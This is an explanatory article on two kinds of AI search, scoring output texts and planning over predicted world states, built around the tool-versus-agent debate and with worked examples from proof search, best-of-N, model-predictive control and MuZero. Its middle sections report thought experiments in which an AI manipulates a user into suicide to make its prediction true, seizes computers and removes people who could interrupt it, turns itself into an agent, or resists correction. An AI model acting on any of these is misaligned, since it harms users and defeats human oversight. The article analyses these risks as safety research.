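# Search over output sequences and search over predicted world states

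## The parts of a search and the dispute over tools and agents

In artificial intelligence, a search is a procedure that generates several possible answers or actions, compares them and keeps the best one. Chess programs search over moves, route planners over roads, and automated theorem provers over steps of a proof. A language model is part of a search when a developer has it write twenty answers to a question and a scoring program picks the one to show. This happens at run time, after training, and lets a developer get better answers by using more computation.

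Some searches score a text on its own properties, such as whether each line of a proof follows from the lines before it. Others predict what an action would do to some part of the world and score the predicted result. Since 2011, writers on AI safety have disagreed about how dangerous a very capable search would be, and about whether the danger goes away if the program only displays its best plan and leaves people to carry it out.

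### The parts of a search

A search has five parts. The generator proposes candidates to compare. The score assigns each candidate a number. The budget limits how many candidates, steps of depth or simulations the system gets through before it chooses. A rule for choosing picks the winner, usually the candidate with the highest score, though a program can also stop at the first candidate that clears a threshold. The last part is what the program does with the winner, such as printing it on a screen or passing it straight to a motor, a stock exchange or another program.

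The result depends on the generator and the budget as well as the score. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), illustrated this with route planning. Google Maps does not check every possible route. He would start building such a program with A-star, a standard method that extends partial routes in order of their length so far plus an estimate of the length remaining. A faster variant guarantees only a route within a known factor of the shortest length. The route chosen therefore depends partly on which candidates the method can reach with little computation, and for hard general problems Yudkowsky did not expect a result close to the true optimum.

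Several more terms come from the study of sequential decisions. The environment is whatever the system's actions affect, such as a chessboard or a road network, and a state is a description of it at one moment. A world model, which can be learned or hand-written, predicts how the environment changes after an action. A policy is a rule or network that maps a situation directly to an action or output. A language model is a policy in this sense, since it maps the text so far to probabilities for the next piece of text. A reward is a number attached to a step, and a value function estimates the total future reward expected from a state.

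Google's own routing research shows how these terms fit a real product. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) represents the world's roads as about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment and each permitted transition is a turn. Every transition carries a reward of zero or less, in other words a cost with a minus sign, and a forbidden turn has a reward of minus infinity. The value of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $r$ is

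$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi} \sum_{(S_t,\,S_{t+1}) \in \tau} r(S_t, S_{t+1})$$

Here $\tau$ is a route that the policy produces, $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$ are consecutive segments of it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over routes, weighted by how often the policy produces them.

### Two procedures side by side

Output search scores candidate texts or answers without predicting what using them would cause. In its simplest form, which the field calls best-of-N, it computes

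$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} s(x, y)$$

The request is $x$, and $y_1$ to $y_N$ are $N$ texts sampled from a model. The function $s$ takes the request and one text and returns a number. The operator $\arg\max$ selects the text with the largest number, and $\hat{y}$ is that text.

World-state planning scores actions by the future they are likely to produce:

$$\hat{a}_0, \dots, \hat{a}_{H-1} = \arg\max_{a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}} \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(S_1, \dots, S_H)\,\big], \qquad S_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid S_t, a_t)$$

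The present state is $S_0$, and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The world model $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. $U$ assigns a number to a whole predicted future, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that number over the futures $P$ allows. A programmer can write $P$ by hand, or a system can learn it, as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero does.

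| | Output search | World-state planning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A text or answer | A sequence of actions |
| What the score reads | The request and the text | Predicted future states |
| World model | Plays no part | Supplies a forecast for every candidate |
| Budget | Number of texts, $N$ | Number of sequences, horizon $H$, futures sampled per sequence |

Suppose a commuter can take a motorway or a back road. The motorway takes 20 minutes on seven days out of ten and 50 minutes on the other three, while the back road always takes 30. If $U$ is minus the travel time, the motorway scores −29 on average and the back road −30, so the planner picks the motorway. If $U$ also deducts ten points for any trip over 45 minutes, the motorway drops to −32 and the planner picks the back road. An output search on the same request might sample twenty written sets of directions and keep the one with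 the clearest wording, without forecasting the traffic. A scorer can also learn forecasts from its training data without anyone programming them in, and the two formulas are too coarse to classify such mixed cases.

### Karnofsky's tool and agent

The dispute over display and execution goes back to an exchange in May and June 2011 between Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, which Tallinn supported. In the published transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky sketches a program he calls the "Google Maps AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system competent across all domains. The program builds a utility function from the user's request. For each possible action, it then predicts the outcome from a fixed set of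 data, scores that outcome, and stores the action if its score is the highest so far. Its last line reports the highest-scoring action to the user.

This matches world-state planning almost line for line, with the prediction function as $P$ and the utility function as $U$, and only the last line makes it a tool.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, generalised the sketch into a distinction between tools and agents. A tool calculates, from an existing data set, which action would maximise some parameter, then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. An agent does the same calculation and then executes the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result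 can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever the calculation is a separate step. He thought this would probably hold for very intelligent systems too, though he called it an intuition and was not highly confident of it.

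Tallinn objected that anyone could restore the missing step with a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the predictor for the best next move and carries it out. In his example, the program asks which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that the extension was probably easy and agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous. He thought the danger came from a greedy or malicious user. When Karnofsky asked which function in the program worried him, Tallinn chose the prediction function.

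### What Google Maps scores

Google Maps matters as an example because it already scores consequences. Live data show current road conditions, which are of limited use to a driver who will reach a junction in 50 minutes. *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks* (Lange and Perez, 2020) describes the system that DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, helped build to forecast traffic. A neural network predicts the travel time for each stretch of road, and the software ranks routes by estimated time of arrival. According to *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020), these forecasts also influence the choice of route, so drivers are directed around a jam that may not have formed yet. The score also accounts for road surface and directness.

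In Google's 2023 routing study, the score used to rank routes affected how often the top route was the one the driver took. Ranking by expected travel time alone matched the driver's route in 38.9 per cent of trips worldwide, while ranking by a reward function learned from drivers' past choices matched it in 49.6 per cent. The learned reward uses predicted travel time as an input, and a fast graph search then finds the path with the highest total reward.

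Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents concerns the last part of a search, when the program either shows a person the best option or acts on it. The distinction applies whether the search scores outputs or predicted world states. Google Maps plans over predicted states and shows the user the best route, while a self-driving car may plan in much the same way and then drive the route itself. Similarly, a program that searches over outputs might show a person the best of twenty draft emails, or it might send the best draft without anyone reading it.

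Yudkowsky argued that a planner that reports its plans and a planner that acts on them would be much alike inside, since both need a world model, a method of planning and some representation of what the user wants. The reporting planner also needs a way to explain its plan, and that explanation must be scored too. He took an example from a reader's comment, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease and the program answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction has come true. Scoring answers for accurate prediction permits this one, and scoring them only for good outcomes would permit a false answer if believing it led to a good outcome.

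These thought experiments assume a world model that covers the user's reactions, but the routing study has no such model. Its candidates are paths through a road graph and its rewards belong to individual turns, so no candidate can score higher by changing what the driver believes. Limiting the candidates and the score in this way protects the driver from manipulation, and it would work just as well in a car that drove itself along the route.

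### Gwern's reply

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen objected to the proposal on different grounds. He argued that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer, partly for economic reasons. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed, and the pressure to remove the supervisor grows as the software improves.

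The larger part of Gwern's argument concerns intelligence. Gwern holds that capable tools already contain search and planning, and that they improve when they choose their own computations. Attention mechanisms let a network concentrate its computation on the relevant parts of an input, and adaptive computation lets it work longer on hard problems. In active learning, a system picks the examples it learns from. On one toy problem, this cuts the number of examples needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that means about 10 examples instead of about 1,000. A text generator that explores longer continuations and scores them for overall quality writes better than one that always takes the most likely next character. Gwern also argues that an agent with enough data to learn when acting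 is useless should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act.

Gwern uses "action" very broadly. A network that chooses which corner of a photograph to examine is acting on its own computation, but its training rewards only a correct label. Exploring longer continuations of a text is a search over outputs. The evidence supports the claim that choosing computations improves performance, but it does not show that a system that does this will also start to score states of the outside world.

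His YouTube example comes closer. The site replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from the rewards that follow its choices. One of its developers credited the large gain to taking account of downstream effects: "We can really lead the users toward a different state." Both versions only display recommendations, but YouTube had changed the quantity it optimised.

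Gwern also doubts that Google Maps is a tool at all. So many drivers follow its advice that the advice changes the traffic, and he supposes that Google constantly tests variants of the service to see how much usage they bring in. He calls the result a "secret agent". If he is right about the testing, Google is running a second, slower search over versions of the product, scored by usage, but the search that finds a route for one driver still scores only the roads.

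Another worry is that the plan itself can be dangerous. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Gwern quotes at length, imagines software that plans its own search for a solution and begins by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. The harm then comes before any answer is displayed. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a danger in the displayed plan. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach almost any goal within its owner's resources, the most effective resource may be the tool itself, in which case the best plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal. One commenter replied that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that never stops. The post's author answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Bostrom's argument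 and the post's both assume that the candidates include plans about computers and people, and that plans are scored by how well they would work in the world.

### The question that remains

Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. He had thought it a strong candidate for the reason AI experts seemed unworried, but in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he no longer believed the experts had such a reason. Others still defend tools. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence had typically treated AI as a utility-directed agent, an abstraction first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. According to Gwern, Drexler expects narrow tools to win out economically.

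In a typical agent today, a language model writes text, and separate software, the runtime, turns parts of that text into web searches, database queries or running code. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this boundary between model and runtime in detail. Permissions and stopping rules are set in the runtime, so a developer can configure the same model as an adviser, which only shows its suggestions, or as an agent, which also executes them. Limiting the model to advice still leaves some risks, including persuasion and human over-reliance.

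If a few lines of code can move a system from one side of Karnofsky's distinction to the other, the score deserves separate attention. Goal-directed risk is the danger that a system steers the world toward an outcome its users did not want, for example by gaining resources or resisting correction. The open question is whether this risk differs between two systems that do the same amount of search, if the only difference is that one scores texts and the other scores predicted states of the world.

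## Search over output sequences

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers. Most kinds of output search rely on this variation. The methods in the table compare pieces ranging from a few tokens to a whole proof.

| Method | Candidate | What the score reads | When the search stops |
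|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search over tokens | An unfinished text | The model's own probabilities for its tokens | Every text kept is complete or too long |
| Best-of-N | A complete answer | The question and the answer | After N answers |
| Majority voting | A final answer | The final answers of the other samples | After N answers |
| Step scoring with a beam | A solution written up to some step | The question and the steps so far | Every solution kept is complete, or the rounds run out |
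| Tree search | Any partial solution in the tree | The question and the steps so far | A solution passes a test, or the budget runs out |
| Formal proof search | A proof step or a whole proof | The theorem and the proof | The checker accepts, or the budget runs out |

### Beam search over tokens

Beam search looks for a text that the model itself considers likely. The score of a text $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a request $x$, is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities:

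$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, extends each with several possible next tokens, and keeps the extensions with the highest overall probabilities. Suppose a model gives the opening word "The" a probability of 0.6 and "A" a probability of 0.4. The most likely continuation of "The" has probability 0.5, and the most likely continuation of "A" has probability 0.9. A program that always picks the most likely next word starts with "The" and produces a text with probability 0.30. Beam search that keeps two texts at each step retains both openings and finds the text with probability 0.36.

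A likely text can still be wrong. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models, using graduate-level science questions and problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen3-235B scored 33.3 per cent with eight beams and 83.3 per cent with a vote among eight ordinary samples, which used about the same number of tokens. The gap was much smaller on the science questions, where one model did slightly better with beams. Widening the beam lowered accuracy or left it unchanged.

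### Best-of-N and its checker

In best-of-N, the scorer can be a second model trained to estimate whether an answer is right, or an ordinary program that runs tests on submitted code. The search succeeds only if the samples include a right answer and the scorer identifies it.

Take a question on which each sample is right with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 16 samples is right is

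$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{16} = 1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97$$

If the checker accepts every right answer and nothing else, the search succeeds 97 per cent of the time with 16 samples and 99.9 per cent of the time with 32.

Now let the checker accept every right answer and also 5 per cent of wrong ones. Wrong answers are four times as common as right ones here, so even a small error rate matters:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.20}{0.24} \approx 0.83$$

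About 83 per cent of accepted answers are right. A program that returns the first accepted answer out of 16 gives a right answer about 82 per cent of the time and a wrong one about 16 per cent, and it accepts nothing in the remaining 1 per cent or so. Drawing more samples only makes the last case rarer, so the success rate cannot rise above about 83 per cent. On harder questions, where only 2 per cent of samples are right, only about 29 per cent of the answers accepted by the same checker are right.

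If a second check made mistakes independently of the first, only 0.25 per cent of wrong answers would pass both, and 99 per cent of accepted answers would be right. Repeated checks by one model seem to help much less. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model judge its own programs on 456 hard programming-contest problems. With eight programs per problem, raising the number of verdicts on each program from one to eight raised accuracy from about 43 to 48 per cent. At least one of the eight programs was right on about 54 per cent of problems, so a perfect checker would have raised accuracy by another six points.

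### Majority voting

Voting needs no scoring model. The program samples N solutions, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each, and returns the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 when sample $i$ gives answer $a$, and 0 otherwise. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tested the method with 40 samples per question. The accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

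Voting can work even when most samples are wrong. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that different valid arguments lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. If 30 per cent of samples give the right answer and the other 70 per cent divide evenly among seven wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 10 per cent and the right answer wins. But if 35 per cent of samples give the same wrong answer, voting selects that answer, and a larger N makes this outcome more certain.

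The method also needs answers that software can match exactly. Matching is easy for a contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. But two correct programs may have no line in common, so Zhang and colleagues counted verdicts on each program instead of matching programs.

### Scoring each step

Suppose a solution goes wrong on its third line. A scorer that reads only finished answers lets the model write everything that follows. A process reward model scores the steps as they appear. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as a model that gives the probability

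$$r_\theta(c_t = 1 \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_{1:t}$ is the solution up to step $t$, and $c_t = 1$ means that step $t$ is correct. The letter $\theta$ stands for the scorer's trained parameters.

To rank complete solutions, a program has to combine each solution's step scores. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the lowest step score to pick the best of eight solutions. Under this rule, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 ranks below one that scores 0.7 on every step, but it would rank higher if only the last step's score counted.

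Step scores can also direct the writing. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, set out a procedure that many later systems resemble. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, it runs as follows:

1. The model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The scorer rates all 16, and the program keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four versions of the next step for each of them, which makes 16 again.
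4. The program repeats the scoring and writing until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds, and then chooses among the final answers.

A variant called lookahead generates up to $k$ further steps before scoring, which takes $N(k+1)$ samples instead of $N$. Snell and colleagues tried these methods with a PaLM 2 model on 500 school competition problems. The step-by-step search beat best-of-N at small sample budgets but often did worse at larger ones, and lookahead generally did worst for the same number of samples. They attributed this to the search exploiting errors in the scorer.

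They trained the scorer by completing solutions many times from each step and estimating how often the completions were right. Its score for a step is therefore a forecast, or a value function in reinforcement-learning terms, but it forecasts only how the text will end. In *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, Li (2025) describes the "state" in such tasks as the problem followed by the reasoning so far, and the transition as appending the next piece of reasoning. Once the model has written a step, the program can construct the next state exactly, without a world model.

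Later studies found large gains for small models. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems, though the best method depended on the model, the scorer and problem difficulty. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter model using step-scored beam search nearly matched a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets.

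### Tree search over partial solutions

Beam search permanently discards a partial solution once its score falls too low, while tree search keeps the alternatives and can return to them. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) divides a tree search system into a part that proposes next steps, a part that estimates how promising a partial solution is, a test for finished solutions, and a strategy for choosing which branch to extend.

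One of Sharon's examples is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 4, 7 and 9, a model might propose 9 × 7 = 63, which leaves 1, 4 and 63, or 7 − 4 = 3, which leaves 1, 3 and 9. The first branch cannot reach 24. If the scorer rates it too highly, the program explores it for a while before returning to the second, where 9 − 1 = 8 and 3 × 8 = 24. Checking the final answer only requires evaluating the arithmetic.

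The simplest strategy, best-first search, always extends the partial solution with the highest score anywhere in the tree. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) works down from the start, favouring branches that have scored well on average and branches it has rarely tried. It adds a new step at the bottom, estimates that step's value, and updates the averages along the path it took. Repeated visits suit language models because a model can propose a different next step each time it is asked.

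Sharon separates tests that need only the output, such as checking arithmetic, from tests that depend on the state of an external environment. A system that runs a written plan in a simulator and scores the resulting state already simulates consequences, so it falls between output search and world-state planning.

### Proof search with a formal checker

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs as code. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean's kernel is a small program that implements Lean's logic and checks expressions written in it. A proof search can use the kernel as its checker, and the kernel is far closer to the perfect checker in the example above than any language model that grades essays or arguments.

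Some systems search one step at a time. At each step, Lean lists the available assumptions and the remaining goals. In a proof of "q and p" from "p and q", one command splits the goal into "q" and "p", and two more close them. A model proposes commands, Lean runs them, and a tree search selects which set of remaining goals to work on next. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). *Reap* (2026) runs an MCTS of this kind inside Lean. In *MathAdv* (2026), adding tree search to an older model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, raised the share of problems it proved from 11.25 to 16.56 per cent.

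Many recent systems have the model write and repair a whole proof file. In *EUREKA*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe the final check in their public proving service. A separate program rebuilds the original theorem and confirms that the submitted file has not changed it or any definition it relies on. It rejects any file that still contains a gap or uses an axiom other than three standard ones, and then replays the proof in the kernel.

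The verdict depends on the theorem, the proof, and the version of Lean and its library, not on who submitted the proof or what happens after someone reads it. If there is a time limit, the verdict can also depend on the computer, since a slow proof can fail on one computer and pass on a faster one. The list of remaining goals is a state in the technical sense, but Lean computes it from the text by fixed rules, so a program can run a step and read the result.

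The checking software can also contain mistakes. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends more checks for proof attempts that may be meant to mislead than for honest ones, where a user needs protection only from accidents. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, which can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original.

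A more common problem is an error in the formal statement. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a proof system from Meta on a public collection of research conjectures written in Lean. It produced short disproofs of several, including the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved long ago. The Lean version omitted a hypothesis, which made it false. The kernel certifies only the theorem as written, so people still have to confirm that it is the one they meant.

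### Current results

Ganguly and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive open model, with no extra training for proofs. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics and program verification, their system proved 1,896 of 2,012 entries, or 94.2 per cent. On PutnamBench, which contains 672 problems from an American undergraduate contest, it proved 670 at an average cost of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. The first attempt proved 83.4 per cent of all entries, and restarts from saved work produced the remaining proofs. Most failures came from a benchmark in graduate probability, where the system proved 354 of 450 targets. Of the 96 it missed, 93 assumed properties of objects that Lean's library does not yet define. The model's reasoning and writing took 86 per cent of the running time, and checking in Lean took 9 per cent.

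Meta's h1 keeps a model working on one file until the checker accepts it or the money runs out. After a rejection, a language model summarises what has worked and what has failed, and h1 continues from there. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO for about $8 each. Moalla and colleagues also gave h1 236 targets that the collection of conjectures listed as open, and it settled eight of them.

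In both systems, the final score depends only on the proof file, but the model that writes the file can also run tools. The kernel's check does not limit what an agent does while it looks for a proof. Ganguly and colleagues let their agents execute commands, so they keep each one in a sealed container without internet access.

Contest programming has no equivalent of the Lean kernel to check answers during the search, and Zhang and colleagues report lower results there. Their full system runs 16 separate threads. In each, the model writes a program and then judges it eight times. If all eight verdicts are favourable, the thread stops. Otherwise the model revises the program using one unfavourable verdict, for up to 16 rounds. The system then submits the program with the most favourable verdicts, which is checked against hidden tests. Accuracy on the 456 problems rose from about 34 per cent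 for a single program to 61 per cent, while tokens per problem rose from about 60,000 to 7.6 million.

### Many samples or one long chain

A reasoning model can also use more computation by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* calls this internal scaling, and calls sampling and scorer-guided search external scaling. With a single chain (N = 1), an outside scorer has no alternatives to compare. The model may detect a mistake and start again, but this depends on the same model that made the mistake. The chain ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches its length limit.

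Longer chains do not always give better answers. Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long chains on problems for which each model had produced both. On easier problems, DeepSeek's R1 was right in 95 per cent of short chains and 72 per cent of long ones. On harder problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with long chains, getting 53 per cent right compared with 48 per cent for short ones.

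Revision can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A model that Snell and colleagues trained to revise its own work did this to about 38 per cent of its correct answers at the next revision. They therefore used a vote or a scoring model to choose among the versions, which turned the chain of revisions back into an output search.

Studies disagree on whether separate attempts or successive revisions work better. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that separate samples did better than successive revisions on 30 contest mathematics problems and 167 programming questions. Applying the same vote or score to the successive answers did not close the gap. Long inputs did not explain it either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not lower accuracy. Models given their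 earlier answers reasoned for less time and produced output closer to what they had already written.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. At 160,000 tokens per problem, successive revisions reached about 49 per cent and separate samples about 45 per cent. Revisions eventually stopped helping, at about 55 per cent, and only adding separate threads took the system to 61 per cent. Two differences between the studies probably account for much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' model had been trained to revise in response to specific criticism, whereas Gu and colleagues gave ordinary models a general request to try again or a list of failed tests. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, while Gu and colleagues compared them at equal numbers of answers, even though later answers in a sequence used fewer tokens.

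Another advantage of separate samples is that they can run at the same time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one long chain used fewer tokens, but voting could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

With a reliable checker, one long run can be cheaper than several separate runs. Moalla and colleagues tested this on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A single extended run succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time at an average cost of $138, counting failures, while groups of three runs cost $202 to reach at least that success rate. At larger budgets, repeated runs reached higher success rates.

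## Planning over predicted world states

A program can score a proof or an essay by reading it, but a list of a robot's movements does not show whether the robot will slip on the floor. The robot's planner therefore needs a world model to forecast where each sequence of actions would lead, and a mistake in the forecast can change which sequence the planner chooses.

### Model-predictive control

Many planners work by model-predictive control (MPC), which repeats a short loop. The planner observes the present state, compares sequences of actions over the next few steps, and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. Then it observes the result and plans again. On each pass it solves

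$$\arg\max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+H}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma^{i} R(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})\right]$$

Here $H$ is the horizon and $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A cost is a negative reward.

Suppose a robot has two routes to its charger, each step has a penalty of 1, and $\gamma$ is 1. The wet route takes 2 steps, with a 0.2 chance of a slip that adds a penalty of 20. The dry route takes 4 steps and has no risk.

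$$C_{\text{wet}} = 2 + 0.2 \times 20 = 6 \qquad C_{\text{dry}} = 4$$

The planner picks the dry route, and the robot takes one step along it. Three steps now remain, while turning back would take an expected 7 steps, 1 to return and 6 for the wet route. The planner therefore chooses the dry route again, and the robot reaches the charger after the planner has run four times.

Replanning matters when something changes. If the camera shows a stack of boxes after the first step, and going around them adds five steps, the rest of the dry route now costs 8. Turning back still costs 7, so the robot turns back. A planner that followed its first plan to the end would not have turned back.

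Now suppose the world model puts the chance of a slip at 0.05. The forecast for the wet route becomes

$$2 + 0.05 \times 20 = 3$$

which beats 4, so the planner picks the wet route. The floor is as slippery as before, and the true expected cost of that choice is still 6. Any estimate below 0.1 leads to the same mistake. Replanning gives little protection here, because the robot crosses without slipping four times out of five and each safe crossing seems to confirm the model.

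*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes a similar error on a real car, a Volkswagen GTI that drove itself round a snow-covered left turn at 5 metres per second. One planner assumed the friction of snow, with a coefficient of 0.25, and kept close to the centre of the lane. Another also kept a backup plan for ice, with a coefficient of 0.10, and took the turn wider and more gently. Both finished the turn on snow, but the planner without the ice plan lost control on another run.

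A short horizon causes a different problem. If the robot looks only two steps ahead, its forecast for the dry route stops halfway, at a cost of 2, before reaching the charger. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) point out in *TD-MPC2* that plain MPC finds plans that are good only over its horizon. Their planner therefore adds a learned value function to estimate what comes after the last predicted step. A correct estimate adds the missing 2 and brings the total to 4. If the value function put the rest of the dry route at 5, the total would be 7 and the robot would take the wet route.

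The planner can compare every option when there are only two routes, but a robot arm whose actions each consist of seven numbers has far too many options for this. A common solution is the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences at random from bell curves and scores each one with the world model. The planner then recentres and reshapes the curves to fit the best-scoring sequences. It repeats these steps several times and uses the centre of the final curves as the plan.

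### MuZero

AlphaZero, an earlier program from DeepMind, planned its moves in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi using rules that its programmers had supplied. MuZero learns its own model from play. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, which neural networks compute:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

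The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as board positions or screen images, into an array of numbers called the hidden state, $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action, $p^k$, and a value, $v^k$. The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps from the present.

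MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, as some proof systems do, but its tree starts from $s^0$ and is made of hidden states rather than partial proofs. When a simulation reaches an action not yet tried from the current node, MuZero runs $g$ once to get a reward and a new hidden state, then $f$ once to get probabilities and a value for that state. It then updates the averages along the path with the discounted total of the rewards and the new value.

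He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the rule for choosing an action $a$ at a node with hidden state $z$:

$$\arg\max_a \left[ Q(z,a) + c\, \pi(a \mid z)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)} \right]$$

$Q$ is the average result of the action so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $\pi$ is the probability that the prediction function gives it. The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. Suppose the search has tried move A 13 times, with an average result of 0.5, and move B 3 times, with an average of 0.4. The network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The two totals are

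$$A:\; 0.5 + 1.25 \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{14} \approx 0.71 \qquad B:\; 0.4 + 1.25 \times 0.4 \times \tfrac{4}{4} = 0.90$$

The next simulation tries B, even though A has done better so far. If B keeps doing worse, its bonus shrinks as its visit count rises, and the search returns to A.

When the simulations run out, MuZero picks a move with probability proportional to its visit count. It plays that move, observes what happens and searches again from the new position. This replanning after each move is model-predictive control (MPC), which Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) describe in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a subroutine that MuZero uses for acting.

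For training, the program stores its games and returns to short stretches of them. It starts from a stored position and runs the dynamics function $K$ steps ahead, using the actions that it actually played. The loss then compares the predictions with what happened:

$$L_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ D_{\text{reward}}(r_t^k, u_{t+k}) + D_{\text{value}}(v_t^k, z_{t+k}) + D_{\text{policy}}(p_t^k, \pi_{t+k}) \Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

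Each $D$ measures how far a prediction was from its target. The target for the reward is the reward $u$ that the game gave. The target for the policy is $\pi$, the share of visits that each move received in the search at that position. The final term, with its own constant $c$, discourages large values of the network's parameters $\theta$. In Atari games, the target for the value combines $n$ real rewards with the search's own estimate, $\nu$, of everything after them:

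$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In board games, the target is the final result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

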